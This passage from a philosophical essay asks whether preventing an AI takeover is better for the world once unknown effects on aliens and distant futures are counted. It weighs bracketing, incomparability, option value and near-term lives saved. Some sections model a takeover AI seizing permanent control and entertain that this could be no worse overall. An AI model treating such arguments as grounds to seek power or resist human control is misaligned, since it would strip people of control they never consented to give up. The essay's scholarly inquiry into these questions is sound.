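This seems right for the old lady crossing the road, because a small known benefit does decide between acts whose remote effects mirror each other. It is much harder to believe for aliens. If one unit of value is worth 10²⁴ lives, a millionth of D_A is worth 10¹⁸ × D_A lives, so one life can outweigh an unfavourable alien effect only if D_A is within 10⁻¹⁸ of zero. Nobody could claim to have weighed alien threats against selection for callousness that precisely.

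Greaves makes a related point with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options. Most people would happily pick either one. They feel much less comfortable choosing under complex cluelessness, which suggests that they don't see it as a tie. This discomfort is weak evidence, since everyday choices with the same structure rarely bother us.

Suppose a person's evidence supports a D_A of −0.01, but she hasn't worked this out. She would say she had no preference between the projects, even with an extra life added to either side, so she would fail the test. Failing it rules out exact equality, but doesn't tell us whether the projects are incomparable or she just hasn't finished thinking. The cancelling reply fails either way, because it needs D_A to be zero.

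### Objections to incomparability

Critics of incomparability vary Hare's case so that the person doesn't know which option is which. Suppose she can't compare a grant for safety research with a grant for a nature reserve. Someone flips a fair coin to decide which grant goes in the left envelope and which in the right, then adds one saved life to the left. Under every distribution in her credal set, the left envelope is better by exactly one life in expectation, so maximality requires her to take it. Yet she knows that if she learned how the coin had landed, she would again have no preference.

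It seems odd to hold a preference you know you would lose by learning more. DiGiovanni replies that principles about deferring to a better-informed self can't justify preferring an option, because they don't determine which option has better expected consequences. In any case, the puzzle doesn't support the claim that the unknown alien effects cancel out. The envelopes balance because a coin toss decided their contents, but no similar chance process determines whether humans or a takeover AI would be more exposed to alien threats.

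Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) raise a more general objection in *Share the Sugar*. They show that if some values are incomparable, two very plausible principles about lotteries conflict. The first is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

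The result concerns outcomes whose values can't be compared. Someone whose probabilities are ranges can be unable to compare her options even if she thinks that any two fully described futures are comparable. The result is more of a problem for someone who thinks that happiness and suffering have no common scale. Even if every pair of options were comparable, this would show only that D has a sign, and D_A could still be far from zero.

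### The best case for cancelling

Someone who argues that the unknown effects cancel out has the strongest case if she drops the claim that they balance exactly. She can weigh the known considerations about aliens as best she can, and apply indifference only to those nobody has thought of. She can also make the weaker claim that, on average, the undiscovered considerations don't oppose the known ones.

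If the considerations we know about were a random sample, the rest would tend to point the same way. Our sample is surely biased, but she can ask why anyone should expect that bias to usually mislead us about the overall answer. Her claim has some room for error, unlike the claim that D_A is within 10⁻¹⁸ of zero.

DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of a bias doesn't justify treating it as zero. He also points out that people trying to do good have often discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. Aliens are a fair example of such a consideration for extinction, since good aliens can make saving humanity worse than letting it die out. They are a weaker example for takeover, because D changes sign under fewer conditions.

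She might instead give more weight to simple arguments, as *A case for ignoring unawareness* recommends. "A takeover AI would waste the future" is simpler than any argument involving alien bargaining. But DiGiovanni points out that trusting simple arguments means assuming that the complicated effects are small in total or that they cancel, and whether they cancel was the original question.

Even if the defender is right about the undiscovered considerations, the known ones still leave the sign of D indeterminate in the less hopeful case, so she would have to narrow the ranges with evidence or settle on a best guess. If v_H is 1, the known considerations leave D above 0.6 when encounter effects are left out, and her argument then helps answer the remaining worry that an undiscovered consideration would reverse the sign.

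## Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of choosing that requires no claim about the size of the unknown effects, not even that they cancel. Under this method, called bracketing, a person bases her decision on the consequences she can compare and leaves out the ones she is clueless about. The paper uses Mogensen's example of a donor choosing between malaria nets and wishes for sick children. Common sense still seems to favour the nets, even after the donor admits that she can't say which donation would be better for the distant future.

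### Two versions of the rule

She has to divide the consequences into parts before she can leave any out. Clifton (2025) calls these parts "locations of value" in *Bracketing cluelessness*, a less technical account of the theory. A location can be a person, a short stretch of a person's life, or a region of space and time. The value of an outcome is the sum of the values at its locations.

Let J be any group of locations, and let V_p(A, J) be the expected value at J of choosing A under the distribution p. Then

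**A is better than B for J if and only if V_p(A, J) ≥ V_p(B, J) for every p in P, and V_p(A, J) > V_p(B, J) for at least one p.**

This is slightly easier to satisfy than the earlier rule, which required a strict advantage under every distribution. If neither option is better for J and their values differ under at least one distribution, she is clueless about J.

In bottom-up bracketing, she checks the locations one at a time. Let K contain every location she is not clueless about. Then

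**A ranks above B if and only if A is better than B for K.**

In other words, she drops each location where she can't compare the options and adds up the rest.

In top-down bracketing, she checks groups of locations instead. A bracket-set is any group she is not clueless about, and it is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it. Then

**A ranks above B if and only if A is at least as good as B for every maximal bracket-set, and better for at least one.**

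Here she starts with everyone and removes no more locations than she must to compare the options. If different ways of doing this favour different options, she gets no ranking.

Kollin and colleagues assign numbers to the donation case. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if she pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if she pays for the nets. The total expected value is therefore 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so the totals don't determine which is better. Both versions of bracketing set aside the effects on future generations and recommend the nets, by 10 to 1.

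### People alive now, later beings and aliens

Suppose a project would lower the probability of a takeover by one in a million, and the takeover would kill all 8 billion people alive. The project then saves 8,000 of them in expectation. It also affects aliens and later beings from Earth, including any minds that a takeover AI would create. If one unit of value is again worth 10²⁴ lives, she might put the effect on later beings from Earth between −5 × 10¹⁶ and +3 × 10¹⁷ lives, and the effect on aliens between −2 × 10¹⁷ and +10¹⁷. The sign of the total is indeterminate, and 8,000 lives are far too few to change that.

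What bracketing recommends depends on exactly what she is unsure about:

| What she believes about the two remote groups | Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|---|
| Either group could gain or lose, independently of the other | Counts people alive now: prevent | Counts people alive now: prevent |
| Either could gain or lose, but whatever one gains the other loses, along with a further 10¹⁶ lives | Counts people alive now: prevent | Counts everyone: don't prevent |
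| Later beings could gain or lose, but aliens lose at least 10¹⁶ lives | Counts people alive now and aliens: don't prevent | Counts people alive now and aliens: don't prevent |
| Aliens could gain or lose, but later beings gain at least 10¹⁶ lives | Counts people alive now and later beings: prevent | Counts people alive now and later beings: prevent |

People alive now get no special weight. If she is sure that aliens would be worse off and unsure only about later beings from Earth, the harm to the aliens outweighs the 8,000 lives.

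The two versions disagree when the remote groups' fortunes are linked, as they could be if humans and aliens would compete for the same resources and waste some of them. She can't say which group would lose, but she knows that together they would lose 10¹⁶ lives. Bottom-up bracketing drops both groups because it considers each one separately, so it recommends prevention even though prevention is worse in expectation on every distribution in her credal set. Kollin and colleagues give a similar case in which one option is worth 20 in total and the other 11, whatever happens, and bottom-up bracketing picks the one worth 11. They therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which always agrees with the total when the total is determinate.

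*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an entry in the forum's competition on cluelessness, defends the other version. On this view, altruism is a response to separate people rather than to a sum, so it matters whether each person has a reason to prefer one option. A person whose prospects could be better or worse under either option has no such reason. One reader replied that people turn to bracketing because the distributions in their credal set disagree, and here the distributions agree. That seems right for someone who wants the best total consequences, like the person in this example.

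Top-down bracketing also has an odd feature. It can recommend A when either half of the population is considered alone, but B when everyone is considered together. Kollin and colleagues accept this because the effects on two people can give an agent no clear reason when considered separately but a strong reason when considered jointly.

### Why bracketed effects are not zero

If two projects each had exactly zero effect on aliens compared with doing nothing, they would be equally good for aliens, but this doesn't follow if she is clueless about both effects. Suppose the projects are identical, except that the second also makes humans slightly more likely to treat aliens well. She may be unable to say whether either is better for aliens than doing nothing, and still know that the second is better for them than the first. So when she chooses between the two, the aliens count in full and could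 outweigh thousands of lives.

Kollin and colleagues discuss an objection suggested by the philosopher Brian Hedden's work on incomparable options. As the sweetened bet showed, a small benefit can break an exact tie but need not decide between incomparable options, so it is unclear why a small benefit to one person should settle the choice when the options are incomparable for another. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes the point in dispute, because on their view, if an agent is clueless about how her options affect someone, that person gives her no reason either way. They have no independent proof of this view and defend it mainly by saying that it gives sensible answers in cases like the malaria nets.

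They also allow that their rankings may describe which option to choose rather than which is better. On that reading, bracketing can require her to prevent a takeover even if she has no view on whether the total consequences would be better, and the sign of D would still be indeterminate.

### What it implies for work on AI takeover

The 8,000 lives in the table come from assuming that the project works. But projects can backfire, and Kollin and colleagues cite examples from Simon Friederich: cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research on new pathogens could help someone make a weapon, and publicizing a danger could give bad actors ideas. If an AI safety project might make a takeover more likely, that risk also affects people alive now, so it remains even when we set aside aliens and the far future.

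Suppose she has $4.5 million. At the price given earlier, malaria nets would save about 1,000 children. If the nets protect a million children, each child's risk of dying falls by one in a thousand. A safety project that was certain to cut the chance of a takeover by one in a million would save 8,000 people in expectation, so both versions of bracketing would favour it. It would still beat the nets at any cost below about $36 million.

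But if the project might instead raise the chance of a takeover by half of one in a million, its effect on people alive now ranges from 4,000 deaths to 8,000 lives saved. She is then clueless about whether the project or the nets would be better for anyone except the million children, each of whom gains far more from a net than from anything the project could do. Bottom-up bracketing counts only these children and recommends the nets. Top-down bracketing lets her include as many as about a billion other people before she becomes clueless, but the nets are still better for every group she can form this way. So doubt about whether safety work succeeds weakens the case for it much more here than doubt about aliens does.

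In a similar discussion under Clifton's post, one commenter pointed out that many people who care about the far future also think AI may soon kill the people who would get the nets, so setting aside the far future needn't favour the nets. Another commenter replied that someone would have to name a project that lowers the risk in expectation and show that it does more good per dollar than the best work on animal welfare, and doubted that either could be done.

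However, animal welfare isn't a safe alternative. Clifton describes a campaign that persuades people to eat fewer animal products. This benefits farmed animals, but less farming can leave more habitat, so there may be more wild animals, whose lives may be worse than nothing. If the campaign harms wild animals and we can't compare that harm with the benefit to farmed animals, bracketing gives no answer, because both groups count. Global health work could have the same problem if the people it saves eat meat.

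### Persons, places or moments

The three groups were a convenient way to divide the consequences, but Kollin and colleagues need to say what the locations are. They leave this partly open, and whether bracketing recommends anything can depend on which locations are chosen.

If the locations are persons, she can't set aside people who may never exist. Suppose humans would fill a distant galaxy with happy people and a takeover AI would fill it with different happy minds. If not existing counts as zero, each of those humans is better off if she prevents a takeover, and each of the other minds is worse off. She isn't clueless about the effect on any one of them, so they all stay in the calculation. Their totals are then indeterminate again, and counting the 8,000 lives doesn't change that.

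If the locations are regions of space and time, the galaxy is one location. It would contain happy beings either way, and if she can't tell which outcome would be better there, she sets the whole galaxy aside. This leaves the Earth in the near future, where she may be able to tell which outcome is better. But a region of space doesn't seem to matter morally in its own right, and Clifton regards neither choice of locations as satisfactory.

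Dividing by region also makes it harder to set aside only the aliens. In the table, someone sure that later beings from Earth would gain could drop the aliens and keep that gain. But aliens would inherit the places that humans would otherwise settle, so each place contains both effects. In the less hopeful case (v_H = 0.2), the earlier ranges for f and v_A put the region's contribution to D between −0.086 and +0.202. If the sign is also uncertain for each place in the region, she has to drop them all, including the gains to humans that she was sure about. If v_H is 1, the region's contribution is positive throughout those ranges, so it counts and favours prevention, but bracketing is unnecessary in that case.

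When a competition judge raised the problem of possible people, Impartial Partially answered that indeterminacy is sometimes correct. If huge numbers of possible people have definite but incomparable stakes on each side, an altruist shouldn't expect a verdict. This position is consistent, but it gives up on reaching a verdict on AI takeover this way.

### The snack and the broken glass

Another reader of the entry proposed a counterexample. An act gives you a tasty snack but leaves broken glass in the ground, which will almost certainly cause someone a nasty injury in about a hundred years. The act also changes the chance of a dictatorship lasting thousands of years, in a direction you can't determine. The dictatorship would affect the injured person far more than the glass, so you are clueless about whether the act is better or worse for her overall, and the same goes for everyone else in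 the future. Setting aside the people you are clueless about leaves only you, since you will be dead before any of this happens, so you are required to act for the sake of the snack.

The reader would have accepted a theory that forbade the act or gave no verdict on it, but not one that required it. Impartial Partially replied that the injured person has no overall preference between the options, and that other moral rules forbid injuring people anyway. The first reply restates the theory, and the second works only for someone who accepts moral rules that don't depend on consequences.

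A better answer is to divide lives into moments. The moment when the glass cuts her is determinately worse, so it counts and outweighs the snack. Kollin and colleagues suggest that the locations might be short episodes in a person's life, and Impartial Partially was also open to this.

Considering moments instead of whole lives also helps in the takeover case. Someone who survives because humans kept control might live for centuries in conditions nobody can predict. Her lifetime as a whole could then be set aside, but her next few decades can still count. This doesn't solve the problem of possible beings, because their moments also exist under only one of the two options.

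### Cycles and later choices

Both versions can rank options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give a case that we can read as three projects, where the benefit to future beings depends on some fact whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1:

| Project | People alive now | Future beings if the fact is true | Future beings if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
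| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

She is clueless about whether A or B is better for future beings, so she sets those effects aside and ranks A above B because it is better for people alive now. She ranks B above C for the same reason. But C is better than A for future beings by 8 or 10, depending on the fact, so she counts those effects and ranks C above A. Each project loses to another because she sets aside effects on future beings in the first two comparisons but not the third.

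Kollin and colleagues suggest that, if she has to pick one of the three, she should rule out a project only if another project beats both it and everything it beats. This rules out none of the three, so she may pick any of them.

A series of offers is harder to deal with. Suppose she has A and can swap it for a slightly worse version, A⁻. If she declines, she can swap A for B, and if she declines that, she can swap A for C. Thinking ahead, she expects to take C at the last step, because C beats A. She would therefore take B at the step before, because B beats C. Her first choice is then between A⁻ and B, and she takes A⁻ because it beats B. She ends up with A⁻, although she could have kept A by declining every offer.

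Kollin and colleagues prevent this by having her first discard any plan that is determinately worse in total than another available plan. This eliminates A and A⁻, since C is better than both. She then uses bracketing to choose between B and C. It favors B, so she has to accept B even though bracketing alone ranks A⁻ above it. They think this is justified because bracketing was only meant to apply when neither plan is determinately better in total.

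They admit that their rule may not recommend research that could show her how to compare effects she now sets aside, even when she plainly should do it. For example, a study of whether planets around small stars can support life could narrow the range for the alien share, f, enough to make the region count again.

One commenter on Clifton's post worried that people who use bracketing would never learn about the subjects they set aside, and would lose influence to people who act on their guesses. Another replied that this depends on whom research into those subjects would affect. If the research has unpredictable side effects on one group and its findings would help a different group, someone who uses bracketing can set aside the first group and count the benefit to the second. If the same beings are in both groups, the findings must be valuable enough to outweigh the worst expected side effects.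 Research on aliens would probably have both effects on the same beings, so the worry remains.

### Bracketing whole views instead of effects

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, applies the idea at a different level. He starts from the problem that cluelessness prevents someone who cares only about total consequences from saying that kicking a puppy is wrong. The kick might shock an onlooker into working harder at an AI safety job, with effects on the far future that nobody can weigh.

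Most people give some weight to more than one normative view, by which DiGiovanni means any combination of a moral theory, principles for forming beliefs and a rule for making decisions. The obvious way to combine views is to average their verdicts, weighted by how much one trusts each view, but a single indeterminate view can make the average indeterminate too. Suppose someone gives 60% weight to a view that scores preventing a takeover anywhere from −100 to +100, and 20% each to two views that score it +10 and +5. The average runs from −57 to +63.

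Metanormative bracketing drops the view on which the options can't be compared and keeps the others, which here leaves a score of +3. It is defined like top-down bracketing, with views in place of locations. DiGiovanni looks for the largest sets of views whose combined verdict is determinate and, between two options, chooses the one that is better according to all those sets. With more than two options, DiGiovanni first removes those that lose to a clearly stronger rival and then, where the views share a scale, compares how much each remaining option wins or loses by.

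The result is probably clear for preventing a takeover as such. Ordinary morality opposes letting billions of people die. Bracketing the consequences favours people alive now, and someone who trusts her best guesses gets a positive D on most of the figures used so far. The view that the total consequences are indeterminate favours neither side, so it doesn't change the result.

The choice between safety work and malaria nets is less clear, because the remaining views favor different options. Someone who trusts best guesses about the far future will say that far more is at stake there. DiGiovanni answers that the two sets of numbers aren't on the same scale, since they rest on different kinds of reasons, and he finds the reasons for precise guesses weak. He therefore leans towards near-term work, though he doesn't call the opposite choice obviously unreasonable. It also matters how much an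 action would sacrifice. If someone has a friend on a safety team at an AI company who urgently needs advice, he thinks she should give her friend the advice that is best on views focused on the far future, because doing so sacrifices little on the other views.

This method might even settle a dispute about aliens that evidence can't, the one between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. Both are principles for forming beliefs, so they belong to different normative views. Take the less hopeful case, with v_A between −0.2 and 0.6 and no encounter effects. Under a self-sampling view with f no higher than 0.36, D is always at least 0.04. Under a self-indication view with f possibly as high as 0.9, D could be positive or negative. If she gives the two views equal weight and measures value on the same scale in both, the sign of the average is indeterminate, so she drops the self-indication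 view and favours prevention.

This doesn't seem like a good reason to act as if aliens were rare. She has learned nothing about them, and she sets aside the self-indication view only because it yields no verdict. If she had instead been unsure how easily life begins, which is an empirical question, she could not have set aside the troublesome possibility in this way. When a reader pressed DiGiovanni on a similar contrast, he agreed that it was fair to be somewhat suspicious of giving normative views this special status.

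Views can also be hard to count. In one of his examples, an engineer must decide whether to leak a dangerous design flaw to the press or report it internally. If she divides her moral outlook into two views, either choice is permissible, but if she splits each view in two, only one choice is.

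## Whether near-term benefits or keeping options open can decide the matter

A takeover could kill everyone now alive. We understand that harm much better than anything aliens might do in a billion years, so one could argue that the benefit of preventing it outweighs the speculative effects. Bracketing leads to similar advice by leaving out the remote effects, but this argument includes them.

### Why adding the benefit isn't enough

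The earlier project lowers the probability of a takeover by one in a million, which saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. Suppose its long-run effects could be anywhere from −1,000,000 to +10,000,000 life-equivalents, each as valuable as saving one life. Adding the 8,000 lives shifts the range to −992,000 to +10,008,000. The sign is still indeterminate, as it was when the sweetened bet paid an extra 0.1. The near-term benefit would make the whole range positive only if it exceeded the worst long-run loss in the credal set, which here means saving an expected total of more than a million people.

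The 8,000 lives don't outweigh the −1,000,000 just because they are more certain. The −1,000,000 is already an expected value, and might represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion life-equivalents. Reducing it again because it is speculative would count the same uncertainty twice.

A larger project wouldn't help either, because the lives saved and the long-run effects grow together. At any size, the comparison is between the 8 billion people alive now and the worst expected loss from preventing a takeover. In the less hopeful case, D could be as low as −0.086. If one unit of value is worth 10²⁴ lives, that is a loss of 8.6 × 10²² lives, or about ten trillion times the current population. Even if a unit were worth only 10¹⁴ lives, the loss would be about a thousand times the current population.

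### Assumptions that would let the benefit win

She could give less weight to distant effects. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, an effect 30,000 years away shrinks by a factor of about ten trillion, and settling other galaxies would take far longer than that. But the same rate makes one death today worse than 20,000 deaths in 10,000 years' time. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey complained in 1928 that discounting of this kind comes from a weak imagination. Magnus Vinding has suggested giving some weight to views that care less about distant consequences, and DiGiovanni agrees that such views can avoid cluelessness, though he has reservations about them. The person in the example can't use them, because she counts everyone equally whenever they live. (Allowing for the chance that the future never arrives is a different matter, and her expected values already include it.)

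Value might also have an upper limit. Thomas Hurka argued in 1983 that each additional life adds less value as the population grows, and MacAskill's "Common-sense Eutopia" appeals to a similar intuition. A limit on the value of the future would also limit how much value preventing a takeover could lose. But the limit would have to be very low, since the worst expected loss must be smaller than the loss of 8 billion lives. And if aliens are common and happy, they may already have brought the universe close to its limit, in which case saving everyone on Earth would add almost nothing either. Applying the limit only to distant beings would avoid this problem, but it would mean favouring people because they live nearby.

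She might do that openly by saying that we owe more to people who already exist. If this only means giving them extra weight, that weight must exceed ten trillion in the less hopeful case. A more principled version starts from Jan Narveson's 1973 remark that we are "in favour of making people happy" but "neutral about making happy people". An entry in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) combines this with the philosopher Johann Frick's idea that our duty is to ensure that anyone we create has a good life, a duty we can also fulfil by creating nobody. The entry calls a being's interest in how it fares a claim, and argues that no number of extra happy beings can outweigh claims.

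On this view, future happy beings don't count in the comparison, however many there are and whether humans, an AI or aliens would create them. The deaths of 8 billion people still count, but so does future suffering, because anyone who would suffer has a claim. If a takeover AI would fill the region with things that feel nothing, and human settlement would include even a small proportion of miserable lives, the claims against preventing takeover could greatly outnumber the claims of everyone alive today.

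The entrant accepts that we remain clueless about how badly off the inhabitants of strange futures would be, but argues that a strong claim needs a probable harm caused by a mechanism we understand. This excludes most speculation about alien threats. It also requires anyone proposing a safety project to show that it would lower the risk of takeover rather than raise it. The entrant admits another drawback of the view, which is that it implies nobody would have been wronged if everyone freely chose to have no more children and humanity ended painlessly.

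People who are unsure which moral theory is right could give weight to several. MacAskill and Toby Ord defend averaging the theories' verdicts, but this has the problem that led DiGiovanni to metanormative bracketing. Lee Elkin (2024) instead proposes voting, in which each option receives the total weight of the theories that permit it. Suppose someone gives 60% weight to a theory that can't compare the options, and so permits both, and 40% to theories that require prevention. Prevention then wins with 100% of the weight, against 60% for not preventing.

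The drawback of voting is that it doesn't account for how much is at stake. If she were 51% confident that shrimps hardly matter and 49% confident that they matter a great deal, then under voting she should eat shrimps for a slight pleasure. Someone who adopts the method to escape cluelessness about aliens has to accept it in cases like this too.

Finally, she could show that the long-run range is narrow. Greaves and MacAskill's claim that all reasonable credal sets favour work on AI risk is an argument of this kind. But the 8 billion lives make the difference only if the lowest value of D lies between −8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and zero. If it is lower, they are too few to make prevention better, and if it is higher, prevention is already better without them. No evidence will ever be precise enough to place the lowest value in that interval, so a successful argument for a narrow range would almost certainly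 make the near-term benefit unnecessary.

### How sure is the near-term benefit?

The figure of 8,000 assumes that a takeover would kill everyone. An AI in permanent control might keep many people alive, and if takeovers killed a quarter of humanity on average, the project would save only 2,000 people. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that people who prioritize the far future pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction than they did a few years ago. One possible reason she gives is that aligning AI now looks more promising. She also suspects that some of the change is sociological, so the shift in attention is weak evidence that takeovers would be survivable.

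A takeover may also be less likely than the reply assumes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says the argument that AI systems will seek power and end up disempowering humanity relies on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which is roughly the idea that gaining power is useful for almost any goal. He finds that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version that strong.

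A low risk is also harder to reduce. On Riché's log-odds assumption, a project that cuts a 10% risk by one in a million would cut a 0.1% risk by only about one in 90 million. It would then save about 90 people instead of 8,000.

People alive now could also lose out if AI arrives later, because superintelligence might help them live much longer. Nick Bostrom has modelled the best time to launch it for their benefit. In his simplest model, launching is better for them even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 96%. In his fuller models, which include diminishing utility and medical advances made without AI, waiting longer can be better.

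Delay matters so much on this view because about 60 million people die each year, or nearly 7,000 an hour. If a safe superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths from the day it arrived, a project that saved 8,000 people by lowering the risk of takeover, but delayed the superintelligence by two hours, would lead to more deaths than it prevented. That assumption is extreme, but a delay of a few days would matter even under a much weaker one.

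Projects that don't cause delay may instead raise the risk of an AI takeover. DiGiovanni's 2025 sequence gives the example of campaigning for the United States to win the race to build advanced AI, which might strengthen democratic values but increase the risk of misalignment. One Anthropic employee works on making AI more capable because they think this lowers existential risk overall, but puts the chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25%. Such work might lower the chance of a takeover by one in a million if the employee is right. Given a 25% chance that they are wrong, it would then cause more deaths than it prevents, in expectation, if being wrong meant raising the chance of a takeover by more than three in a million.

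The near-term benefit is still easier to study than the behaviour of aliens, because people can investigate whether a particular safety project slows development or intensifies a race. But each project needs its own evidence before anyone can conclude that it saves people alive now.

### Keeping options open

A different reply is that human control lets later generations decide. They could learn much more about aliens than we know and change course if our guesses are wrong.

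Charbel-Raphaël, who co-founded the AI safety course ML4Good, made this argument about extinction in a forum exchange with Buhler. He said that extinction removes every option, including the chance to correct our mistakes, whereas survival preserves the ability to solve new problems. He thought this gave people a reason to reduce existential risk that didn't depend on estimating total welfare across cosmic history. He also argued that if civilization would collapse if everyone adopted cluelessness, people need some way to decide what to do, and that preserving options is a principled one.

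Buhler replied that the argument is still about total welfare, because options are good for everyone only if people eventually use them well. Someone who instead values the survival of agents from Earth for its own sake, whatever they do to others, has given up impartial concern for welfare and needs to explain why favouring agents from Earth isn't arbitrary. If we must find some way to choose despite the uncertainty, Buhler finds it easier to justify setting aside long-term effects and reducing the suffering of animals we can help now. Charbel-Raphaël called Buhler's reply a good comment.

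Buhler is right that option value can't replace a judgment about consequences, but it can change that judgment. Consider the worst combination in the less hopeful case, where aliens would claim 90% of the region and produce 0.6 per unit. The alien inheritance is then 0.54, compared with 0.2 if humans settle the region themselves. Let c be the probability that humans who would otherwise have expanded discover this and leave the region to the aliens. That adds 0.9 × (0.54 − 0.2) × c to the value of human control, so

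**D = −0.086 + 0.306c**

D is positive when c is above about 28%. Unlike the 8,000 lives, option value can be large enough to matter, because it affects how the whole region is used.

For humans to yield, three things have to happen:

- **They learn the truth.** They need to know how common aliens are and what they would do with the region, and they need to know it before they have used the resources themselves. The first meeting may come too late for that, though astronomy and better theories might provide some answers sooner.
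- **They care.** They must still want what is best for everyone, even after long competition that may have favoured settlers with other concerns.
- **They give up the resources.** Those who want to yield also have to restrain everyone else.

If each of these has a two-in-three chance given the ones before it, c is about 30%, which is just enough. If each has a one-in-two chance, c is 12.5% and D is still about −0.05. People might also misjudge the aliens and yield to worse ones.

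Humans could also keep the region and learn to use it better. But v_H is the expected value of human control, so it should already include that possibility. Adding a bonus to v_H because human control is flexible would count the possibility twice, unless the original estimate left it out.

A takeover AI could probably learn about aliens at least as well as humans could, and it would be better able to enforce a decision to yield. It would normally have no reason to care, though some AIs might be exceptions. If an AI that would otherwise have expanded yields with the same probability c, D is −0.086 + 0.086c, which is never positive. So the argument works only if humans are more likely than the AI to act on what they learn.

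There is also good reason to expect human control to keep more options open. Humans could later hand power to an AI if they found that it would do better, but after a takeover, which is permanent by definition, they could not take it back without the AI's consent. This doesn't put a minimum on c, however. DiGiovanni points out that empowering our successors doesn't help with mistakes that become irreversible before anyone understands them, or if those successors don't share our values. If a person's range for c starts at 10%, D could still be negative, at about −0.055. If they can defend a minimum of 30%, D can't be negative, provided that encounters don't favour the AI.

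### Learning as a third option

Several critics think learning should be the exception to cluelessness. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum comment, calls it hard to believe that nobody can justify even basic learning, since it is supposed to be useful for almost any goal. But learning would also be useful to a takeover AI, so its usefulness to whoever learns doesn't make it good for everyone.

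One competition entrant divides our choices into intervening, doing nothing and exploring, which includes studying the internal workings of AI systems, testing them in isolation and building early-warning systems. The entrant argues that we need to know what a good future looks like before we intervene, but can explore as long as we recognize that we don't know. Exploring also gives us some chance of learning something new about our effects, while doing nothing gives us none. On this argument, the most we can lose by exploring is the time, money and computing power we put into it.

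This comparison is too simple, because other people go on learning when one person does nothing, and exploration can do harm beyond using up resources. For example, a discovery about how AI systems work could help someone build a more dangerous one. DiGiovanni similarly points out that saving money for future altruistic projects might encourage others to save when they would otherwise have paid for something urgent. We would also learn little about aliens from the entrant's projects, although we might learn what a takeover AI would do.

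Elliott Thornley won the competition with a more precise argument about third options. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that he argues some choices are worse than others even under imprecise credences. In the earlier table with four options, for example, option Y is worth +1 under both distributions, but tossing a coin between W (+5 and −2) and X (−2 and +5) is worth +1.5 under both. Thornley would therefore rule out Y, which is not the best option under either distribution, and choose an option that is best under at least one.

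This doesn't settle whether to prevent a takeover, because when the sign of D is indeterminate, prevention and non-prevention are each best under some distribution. Clifton, one of the judges, also thought that being best under one distribution was very weak support for an option. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

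### Reasons that don't depend on total consequences

DiGiovanni's argument applies only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. *Cluelessness* points out that rules such as avoiding dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who have no idea which action has the best total consequences. A person can oppose a takeover because it would take control from billions of people who never agreed to it, or because she wants to protect her children. These are good reasons, but they don't show whether the universe as a whole would be better off without a takeover.

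James Aitchison (2026), in *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, thinks that even impartial altruists should begin with the reasons for and against particular acts rather than an estimate of total welfare. In the discussion, a defender of this approach said that people shouldn't need a complete global comparison before acting on the reasons they have, but conceded that the approach doesn't always give an answer, even for malaria nets, because of their uncertain effects on animals. Harm to aliens would be a reason of the same kind, so someone who starts with reasons still has to decide how much it counts.

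Ordinary morality also distinguishes between causing harm and failing to prevent it. A company that builds an AI that might seize control imposes a risk of death on people who haven't consented, which most moral codes forbid without a very strong justification. Someone who declines to fund safety research imposes no such risk. She may have a duty to help others, but she could fulfil it by buying malaria nets. Non-consequentialist reasons are therefore stronger as an objection to reckless development than as a reason for a donor to choose safety research over other good causes.
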